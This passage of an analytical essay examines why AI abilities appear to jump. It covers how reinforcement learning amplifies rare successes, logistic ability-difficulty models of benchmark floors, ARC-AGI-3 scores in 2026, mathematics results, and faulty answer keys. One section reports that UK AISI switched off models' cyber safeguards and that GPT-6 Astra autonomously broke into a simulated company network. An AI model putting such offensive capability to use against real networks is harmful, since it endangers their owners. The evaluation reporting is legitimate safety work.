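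*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tested this with five points of English grammar. It tracked three models with 35 to 130 million parameters through early pretraining, and separated test items by what had appeared in the models' training text. Accuracy consistently became high on the items that stood in for training examples before it did on the others. This is evidence of a delay, though a delayed improvement can still be gradual. The models were tiny by current standards.

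### How reinforcement learning magnifies a small success rate

Reinforcement learning is a simpler way that ability could rise suddenly, because it can turn a small difference in success rate into a large one. Usually, a model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If one of 16 attempts earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn zero, the successful attempt gets a training signal of 1 − 1/16, or about +0.94, and each failure gets about −0.06. If all 16 fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

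A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a group of 16, while a model that succeeds on 5% has a 56% chance. Out of 1,000 groups, the first model would learn from about 16 and the second from about 560. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the gap tends to widen. But a tester who gave each base model ten attempts would more likely than not see no success from either.

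Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a training run needs. They built a puzzle world in which a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but a few chests have changed and open only with a hammer. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They trained small models on millions of example games, controlling how often those games showed the switch to the hammer, and then applied reinforcement learning.

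The results were nearly all or nothing. The world had nine such rules, each with its own obstacle and tools. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of them, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some but not all. One run never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching tools for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool after repeated failures, and applied this to every rule.

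Before training, the researchers could calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, and this number predicted which runs would succeed. One run in ten succeeded when the expected number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

The table applies the figure of 35 to groups of 16 attempts, assuming that the success rate stays fixed.

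| Success rate | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Groups needed for 35 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 15% | about 240 |
| 5% | 56% | about 63 |
| 20% | 97% | about 36 |

With a budget of 500 groups, the model at 1% would probably improve rapidly, while the model at 0.1% probably would not. A smooth improvement in pretraining could therefore become a jump in ability after reinforcement learning, even if each stage worked as before.

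The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts, because a second success in the same group adds little. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided the same 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 or 16, nine runs in ten took off, compared with only one in ten for groups of 256.

Below the threshold, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. But at one level of rarity where no run had learned the switch, raising the budget four to eight times led 15 of 20 runs to learn it, almost exactly the number the formula predicted.

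The models had at most 85 million parameters. The researchers expect the figure 35 to be specific to their puzzle and training method. The dependence on successful groups is more likely to hold in other settings, because it follows from how GRPO works.

### Starting from no successes

In several experiments, researchers have trained models on problems that the models had failed at every attempt. In some of these experiments, the initial failures were partly bad luck. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems that a model had failed on all of its first eight attempts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65% of them at least once. But eight failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 31%, and repeated attempts during training would have produced some successes even if the model had learned nothing.

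The same caution applies to *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026), in which Zhu, Liu and colleagues describe hard mathematics problems as going abruptly from unsolved to solved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. In one run, an average of 120 problems changed from unsolved to solved after a training step, while 116 changed from solved to unsolved. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would appear solved in about half of such checks. Much of this movement was therefore probably chance.

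Zhu and colleagues found that on problems the model later solved, its failed attempts tended to show more uncertainty near the beginning, as if several approaches were still open. They used this difference to vary the penalties for failed attempts, so that a group with no successes still produced a training signal. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 10 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but that is only three of its 30 problems.

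*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a zero score that was harder to raise. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten points each, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded during training. Three methods designed for rare rewards did no better than plain reinforcement learning. Two of them try to reward useful intermediate steps by measuring how much each step raises the chance of eventual success. If no continuation succeeds, that chance is zero before and after every step, so these methods have nothing to reward.

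Adding easier examples worked. When half of the training networks had five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones too. Adding only networks with two branches, or only networks with very short branches, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on larger networks. A mixture of all the sizes also worked, which is useful because a developer may not know in advance which difficulty is right. A model trained only on the five-by-five networks could solve about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

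Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easy mathematics problems to training left a model solving fewer hard ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 256 hard problems, with and without 256 easy ones. With the easy problems, progress on the hard ones was faster at first but soon levelled off. Training concentrated on problems where the model was already earning rewards.

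The two results may differ because every network puzzle has the same solution procedure, whereas two mathematics problems may have little in common. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. It compares two kinds of practice puzzle, about equally difficult, as preparation for a harder kind that involved finding patterns. Practice on matching patterns led to near-complete success on the harder puzzles, but practice on comparing numbers did not.

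Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. They gave the model the opening of a human-written solution to continue, and trained it on problems both with and without this help. When tested without hints, it solved about 10% more of the hard problems than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) reports that the average reward on hard problems from the MATH benchmark was 0.09 with no hint and 0.79 with the longest. That increase is only useful if what the model learns carries over to problems without hints.

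The clearest jump in ability came from giving partial credit. Sun and colleagues wrote puzzles in a new programming language, based on a 2010 game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, and plain reinforcement learning did not improve its score.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of its test cases that it passed. That reward alone soon stopped helping, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct. When they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100%.

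The model may have been improving during the long plateau. At the paper's standard setting of 768 attempts per step, it would have made about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps. Even a 0.1% success rate would have given it around 350 successes to learn from, while a small test would usually have found no successes.

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, but in the 2022 experiments that introduced the term, models did well on their training examples long before they could handle new ones. Here the model was failing on the training problems themselves before the jump. The result is strong evidence for a sudden change within one training run, but it doesn't show how the outcome would vary with model size.

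It also counts against the view that reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at what they can already do, as it mostly did in the Qwen business tasks. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training tasks jumped to about 70% after around 200 steps. On combinations of features it had never trained on, the rate rose from near zero to 60–70%. It stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

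Models can fail to learn a problem even when some of their attempts reach the right answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined such problems and found that the reasoning behind the correct answers was much worse than on problems the models did learn, and that it hardly improved with training. Rewarding these lucky answers also reinforces the faulty reasoning that came with them.

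Partial credit also has limits. On a harder family of the robot puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model learned to pass a few more test cases, then stopped improving without ever writing a fully correct program.

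## How the set of unsolved tasks shrinks

A model can learn a single task abruptly while the set of tasks at chance shrinks gradually, because different tasks rise above chance at different times. But if dozens of tasks are about equally hard, they can all rise above chance within a few months even if ability improves at a constant pace.

### A model of ability and difficulty

Suppose that every task has a difficulty, b, and that the best AI system of the day has an ability, θ, on the same scale. The system's success rate, p, then follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

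p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The slope, a, determines how quickly the success rate rises as ability passes that point. Psychologists use the same kind of curve to measure pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale.

With a slope of 1, the gap θ − b equals ln(p/(1 − p)) and is measured in logits. A success rate of 5% corresponds to −2.94 logits, 50% to 0 and 95% to +2.94.

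A task counts as unsolved here while its success rate is below 5%. If ability grows by one logit every three months, the success rate on a single task takes about a year and a half to rise from 5% to 95%, because that rise covers 5.9 logits.

The table shows two invented collections of tasks, starting when the easiest task in each reaches 5%. Difficulties are spread evenly over 20 logits in the broad collection and over one logit in the narrow one.

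| Quarters elapsed | Broad: tasks unsolved | Broad: average score | Narrow: tasks unsolved | Narrow: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 3% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.7% | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.6% | 0% | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 7% | 0% | 63% |
| 6 | 70% | 16% | 0% | 93% |
| 20 | 0% | 85% | 0% | over 99.9% |

In the broad collection, 5% of the tasks rise above chance each quarter, and the last one does so after five years. In the narrow collection, every task rises above chance within one quarter, and the average score then takes about six more quarters to reach 97%. Ability grows at the same speed in both cases, so a set of tasks rising above chance all at once is not evidence, on that basis alone, that ability jumped.

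PaLM rose above chance on 42 of the 87 BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier models had scored at chance. The lead it needed over its predecessors to do this depends on how widely the tasks' difficulties were spread. PaLM would have needed a lead of almost ten logits if the difficulties had covered 20 logits evenly, but only one logit if they had covered two.

People who build hard benchmarks may cause some bunching. They often look for tasks that people can do and current AI systems can't, which rules out both very easy and very hard tasks. When Humanity's Last Exam was released, for example, the leading models could answer almost none of its questions.

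Long gaps between releases exaggerate the effect. If releases came only at quarters 0 and 4, the average score on the narrow collection would jump from 3% to 63%, and scores on a fifth of the broad collection would rise above the floor on a single day.

The 5% line only approximates the measured floor, which depends on the number of attempts. One quarter after a task crosses the line, the system succeeds on 12.5% of attempts, so it still has a 26% chance of failing ten in a row. Small tests can therefore make tasks that left the floor at the same time appear to have left it at different times.

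### Two collections with the same average

The steeper a task's slope, the faster its score rises. With a slope of 3, the score goes from 5% to 95% in about two quarters instead of six. But a tester can't tell from the average score whether individual tasks have steep slopes.

Two collections of tasks can have the same average score at every date, tracing the same S-curve, even though their individual tasks improve differently. In collection A, all the tasks have the same difficulty and a slope of 1, so their success rates rise together. In collection B, each task goes from 0% to 100% when ability reaches its difficulty, and the difficulties follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution, centered on the difficulty of the tasks in A.

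When the average score reaches 5%, scores on every task in A are starting to rise above zero, while 95% of the tasks in B are still at zero. When the average reaches 50%, half of B's tasks are still at zero, but none of A's are. A tester can tell A from B only by looking at the results for each task, or at how abruptly a system masters a single task.

The model also relies on two strong assumptions, that one number can describe a system's ability and that this number grows steadily. Records from 2026 give reason to doubt both.

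### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, one of the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM scored at chance, is now called ARC-AGI-1 and has had two successors. Its creator, François Chollet, noted in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, which Chollet called a "step-function increase".

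On the logistic curve, rising from 0.1% to 5% takes four logits, the same as rising from 5% to 75%. Capability could therefore have improved as much during the four years when scores barely rose as it did during the jump that followed. The jump was still much faster, coming in the same year that GPT-4o scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which may have helped.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple two-dimensional games that come without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and how to win. At launch, the best frontier system scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*.

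Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results from the standard harness, the software that shows each game to the model and sends the model's moves back to the game. The harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model selects.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard score | Score in logits | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best system at launch | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
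| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 | +1.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | +1.5 | +0.9 |

All five gains are of similar size in logits, although in percentage points the first two are tiny and the next two very large. From the start of June to the start of September, the best score rose by 4.7 logits, almost five times as fast as in the invented example. At that pace, the best score on a task rises from 5% to 95% in under four months.

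The logits are only a rough guide, because an ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, and so is not a success rate. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The table omits GPT-6.2 Astra because it did not set a record on the standard harness, where it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Its better-known score of 100% appeared on 17 November on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. That run used a provider adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories instead of relying only on the model's notes.

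The adapter makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best scores as 62.7% without it and 99.9% with it. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending only on the effort setting, a difference equal to most of the record's rise between July and September.

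Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% therefore mixes two set-ups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. Without the adapter, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 3.0 logits over Sol in eight weeks.

The gain may be larger when both models have similar memory features. In July, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and summaries on the public games, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra, at the same maximum effort, scored 98.6% with the adapter on games that ARC Prize does not publish. The 38.3% and 98.6% scores are 4.7 logits apart, but they come from different games, and near 100% a few extra mistakes change the logit figure a lot.

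On the standard harness, Astra led Claude Opus 5 by 1.4 logits, a little less than the two previous gains. Those scores don't fit ARC Prize's description of Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" very well, but the adapter scores fit it better.

### Signs of progress before the climb

A little progress on ARC-AGI-3 was visible before GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both slightly below the best score at launch, so scores showed no improvement in spring. The top score first rose in June, to 1.5%, and passed 5% in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, eight weeks before Astra.

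The size of the apparent jump depends on which companies' models are included. OpenAI's successive models scored 0.43%, 7.8% and 62.7%. Both increases are almost exactly three logits, though the second is far larger in percentage points. Including Anthropic's models adds Opus 5, at 30.2%, between the last two.

That middle point is disputed. OpenAI says Sol would beat Opus 5 if Sol's memory features were switched on. According to The Decoder, the dispute is about whether the official tests used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. If so, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 comes from the interface.

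Intermediate scores on ARC-AGI-3 are common, which suggests that models can learn to solve part of the benchmark without solving all of it. ARC Prize's leaderboard has scores for 19 models or model families dated between 9 July and 17 November. Seven are below 5%, six are above 95% and six are in between. xAI's scores rose over three releases, from 0.32% for Grok 4.5 in July to 2.11% for Grok 4.6 in August and 10.05% for Grok 4.7 in September.

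Performance on single levels seems to change more abruptly. ARC Prize found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on the games they solved. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning retained, solved all six.

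This suggests that ARC-AGI-3 is closer to collection B than to collection A. A model that scores 30% or 60% has probably figured out some games and not others. If so, the floor set shrank over several months, a few games at a time, even though each game left it quickly.

In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gave $10,000 as the foundation's limit for testing a model on the 55 unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost about $26,000, so some of the rise since June may reflect extra spending.

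The annual ARC Prize competition is a slower example, in which budgets are much smaller and programs must run offline. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. That is a gain of 3.5 logits in a year, or about 0.9 a quarter, close to the pace assumed in the invented example. A reader who saw only the two annual results might well call the change a breakthrough.

### The UK institute's simulated networks

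The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can attack computer networks without help. It uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI explains that in most of these ranges, experts arrange the weaknesses in a chain, so that each step of the attack makes the next one possible.

A tester can score partial progress through a chain of steps. Suppose a range has 30 steps, and a run ends at the first step the agent fails. The table shows how the results change as the agent's chance of passing each step rises.

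| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.6 | 4% |
| 95% | 15 | 21% |
| 99% | 26 | 74% |

A tester who ran each of the first two agents ten times would probably not see either complete the whole chain. But the second agent gets more than twice as far along the chain as the first, and the tester could easily detect that difference in ten runs.

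AISI could track partial progress on its ranges before any model completed one. In early 2026, it measured how well seven language models could carry out long attack sequences on two ranges. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of them, "The Last Ones", which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

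AISI's estimate of the pace of progress rose in the same period. Its cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated the horizon's doubling time at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the newer trend. If each doubling adds the same amount of ability, the revised estimate means ability was growing 1.7 times as fast as first estimated, so the assumption of steady growth was already failing before the summer.

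GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, without a recorded period of partial success. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, writes that experts spent five months building it and that AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time. It had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route planted by its designers. AISI reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

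| Model | Date on the ARC-AGI leaderboard | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September 2026 | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

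AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what the public could do with the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Breaking into a real company's network while defenders were active would probably be harder.

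### How large a jump Zero Energy requires

A moderate gain in ability could produce the year's clearest apparent jump, from no successes to no failures. At 95% confidence, 12 successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, and 12 failures in a row with a rate as high as 22%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, the two models could be as little as 2.5 logits apart.

Gains on other tests were not far below that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on several sets of cybersecurity challenges. On CyScenarioBench, a set of full attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, a gain of 1.4 logits. On the challenges labelled Easy in another set, FrontierCyber, it rose from 14% to 63%, or 2.3 logits. An average over challenges of mixed difficulty rises more slowly than the success rate on each one, so the gains on individual challenges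 were probably larger than these.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time but completed about a quarter of the attempts on CyScenarioBench, so it could already do some of this kind of work. A forecaster who knew only the Zero Energy result could not have known how close the model was.

Partial progress is harder to measure on Zero Energy than on The Last Ones, because a network without a planted route has no fixed list of steps to count. Counting steps would also miss the progress of an agent that bypassed them, as some did in the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

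The choice of models also limits the evidence. The published comparison covers three models from one company, two at the top of the scale and one at the bottom. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 scored between Sol and Astra, and it might do the same on Zero Energy. AISI expects to test models from other developers. Until it does, nobody can tell whether success rates on this network rose steeply or only appear to have done so because AISI hasn't tested the models in the middle.

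UK AISI found that raising an agent's computing budget affects both the measured difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models seem to improve. Two testers who set different budgets could therefore disagree about whether agents suddenly became able to solve a range.

Irregular's results also cast doubt on the idea of a single scale of difficulty:

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
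|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates did not fall from each row to the next, as they would if the labels matched difficulty for the models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Small samples could explain part of this. Human experts and AI models may also find different things difficult. If so, ranking floor tasks by human difficulty is a poor way to predict the order in which models will solve them.

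### Famous open problems in mathematics

An open mathematics problem is a floor task for people as well as for AI systems, because nobody has solved it. It stops being open once someone publishes a proof, so unlike other floor tasks, it has no success rate to follow from 5% to 95%. One success in a thousand attempts is enough to solve it, provided someone can check the proof.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many had fallen. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, by AI systems or by people working with them during a wave of such results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

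Fewer than 32 resolutions in 34 years is less than one a year, while 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year. That is 16 times the rate in the best earlier year, an increase too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

Ranking problems by mentions means nobody has to judge which ones matter. But mentions measure attention, and a problem can attract attention because it is useful or easy to state as well as because it is hard. The ranking can also understate earlier progress. A problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions than one that stayed open until 2026, so it was less likely to reach the top 100. This bias could explain some of the contrast, but hardly a factor of more than 60.

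Most of the AI results in the wave were not counterexamples, the kind of result a computer might be expected to do best at, since a single example is enough to disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So the problems weren't solved around the same time merely because they all needed the same kind of search.

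The solutions may have bunched together because people had already solved the easier problems. Mathematicians had not managed to solve any of those left on the list, but some may have been only slightly too hard for them. A solver whose ability rose past that of the best mathematicians would then solve many of these in quick succession. If this is right, the pace should slow once they are solved, unless ability keeps growing quickly.

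### One attempt at 4,000 problems

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The full solutions therefore covered about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried.

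The same figures are consistent with very different sets of tasks that the model can't solve. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. If the model made one attempt per problem, the results can't show whether it always solves the same 6% of the problems or has a 6% chance of solving each one. In the second case, ten independent attempts at each problem would solve 46% of them. A single failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%, so it is very weak evidence that the model can't solve any particular one of the 3,628 problems without a result.

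More attempts would help separate these cases, and they are affordable. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, retrying all 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million.

Success rates also depend on which problems are chosen. OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%, far above the 9% of problems for which it got any result in October. A longer list probably includes harder problems, so the lower rate is not evidence that the model had become weaker.

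### Early signs in mathematics

Mathematicians were not expecting results on this scale. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects some of their early responses. Tim Santens had thought of a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and wrote that he was stunned.

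There had been earlier signs, mostly on other problems. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. By August, AI systems were solving the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős often enough that Quanta Magazine published *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). AI systems solved these problems in roughly the order a difficulty scale would predict, with competition problems first, then less central research questions, then famous conjectures.

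For any one conjecture, the signs of a coming proof were much weaker. A proof that fails at its last step gets no credit, and a failed attempt may never become public. The nearest thing to partial credit is a special case or a weaker theorem. The quasi-Riemann result was one such sign, but it came only about six weeks before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

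Gaps between models could explain much of the suddenness of the October results, though probably not the change over the whole six months. The public saw 372 results on one day, but OpenAI may have been able to produce some of them weeks or months earlier. Both the October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from models that outsiders could not test. Giving the same 4,000 problems to a series of older models, with the same prompt and computing budget, would show how many those models could already solve.

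## Zeros that do not reflect a lack of ability

Giving older models the same 4,000 problems would be a fair test only if lack of ability were the only possible cause of failure. More attempts don't help if the answer key is wrong, as it was for the problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed 10,000 times. A system can also score zero because of a poor prompt, a missing tool, a time or token limit that is too low, a refusal, or a decoding method that never produces the right answer.

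### Why faulty tasks collect on the floor

A task is faulty if correct work on it earns no credit. If 5 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are faulty, the average score can't exceed 95%, which hardly matters while the best systems score 20%. But systems earn credit only on the sound tasks, so the faulty ones make up 10% of the tasks still scored zero when 50 remain, half when 10 remain, and all of them when 5 remain.

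Rejecting questions that models can answer, as was done for Humanity's Last Exam, can raise the share of faulty questions in a benchmark before its release. A question with a wrong answer key usually survives this filter because correct answers are marked wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. If 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 90% of the sound ones, the filter leaves 97 sound questions and 30 faulty ones, raising the error rate from 3% to about 24%.

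### What audits have found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude faulty tasks from a set of real software problems with automatic tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, from which OpenAI selected 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks.

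OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- 49 had tests that insisted on one particular way of writing the solution.
- 26 had tests for features that the problem description did not mention.
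- 7 had other faults.

In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a programmer who fixed the problem but chose another name would fail.

A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, so the record of 80.9% was already close to the practical limit. The faulty tasks made up at least 16% of the benchmark but 59% of the tasks that were difficult for o3.

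Humanity's Last Exam had more errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), working at Alibaba with outside experts, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. On text-only questions where they changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 19% to 49%. Across all text-only questions, the models gained 8 to 12 percentage points, which implies that roughly a quarter of those questions had an error that affected scoring.

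These gains may be somewhat overstated. The reviewers used models' answers to help find errors and suggest corrections, which could have changed some answer keys to match the models' mistakes. However, human experts made the final decisions.

Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, at first badly underestimated how many of the problems had errors. When it reviewed a random sample for a second time, it found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version came out in June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, leaving 338.

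The audit changes the meaning of an earlier study of FrontierMath's floor set. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counted 165 problems that any model had ever solved, out of 290 in the lower three of the benchmark's four tiers. Epoch then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, for a total of 132 per problem. Every attempt failed, which would normally mean that the model's success rate on each problem was at most about 2%. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, Epoch concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach for the models of the time.

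But 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, including ten public ones, turned out to have errors. If the ten retested problems were typical, about four of them had errors. If the answer key is wrong, a run of 132 failures is not evidence of a lack of ability. Some of the errors may have been too minor to stop a model from getting credit, so the true size of the floor set in 2025 is unclear.

Errors do less damage to comparisons of average scores. According to Digital Applied (2026), Epoch found that every model scored higher on the corrected problems but the rankings stayed similar. A wrong answer key lowers the scores of all good models by about the same amount, so it can leave their order unchanged while keeping scores on a solvable task at zero.

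### Telling a faulty task from a hard one

Many of the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark are faulty, but forecasters can't dismiss them all as errors. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks, most of them nearly solved, and inspected every question that at least one leading model had missed. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the failures. After the researchers removed or corrected these, real failures remained, and on most of the benchmarks no model got everything right. For example, when asked what "got full of ink" after someone stirred coffee with a pen, most models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

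One way to find wrong keys is to compare strong and weak models. On a hard but sound question, stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones do. When the key is wrong, they agree with it less often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, built a test on this difference. They started from the logistic curve for ability θ and difficulty b, and added a lower limit, c, and an upper limit, d:

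P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

To find questions with wrong answer keys, Land and Bikel used answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They fitted two versions of a statistical model to each question, one in which a strong enough AI model always matches the key and one in which it never does, and flagged the questions where the second fitted better. Of the 200 questions with the strongest flags, 95% were judged to have wrong keys, although another language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the judging.

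This method doesn't work on a question that every model gets wrong, because there is no difference between strong and weak models to measure. However, models that are guessing tend to give different answers, so if every model gives the same one, the answer key may be wrong. The models may also share a misconception, so an expert still has to check.

### Prompts and training data

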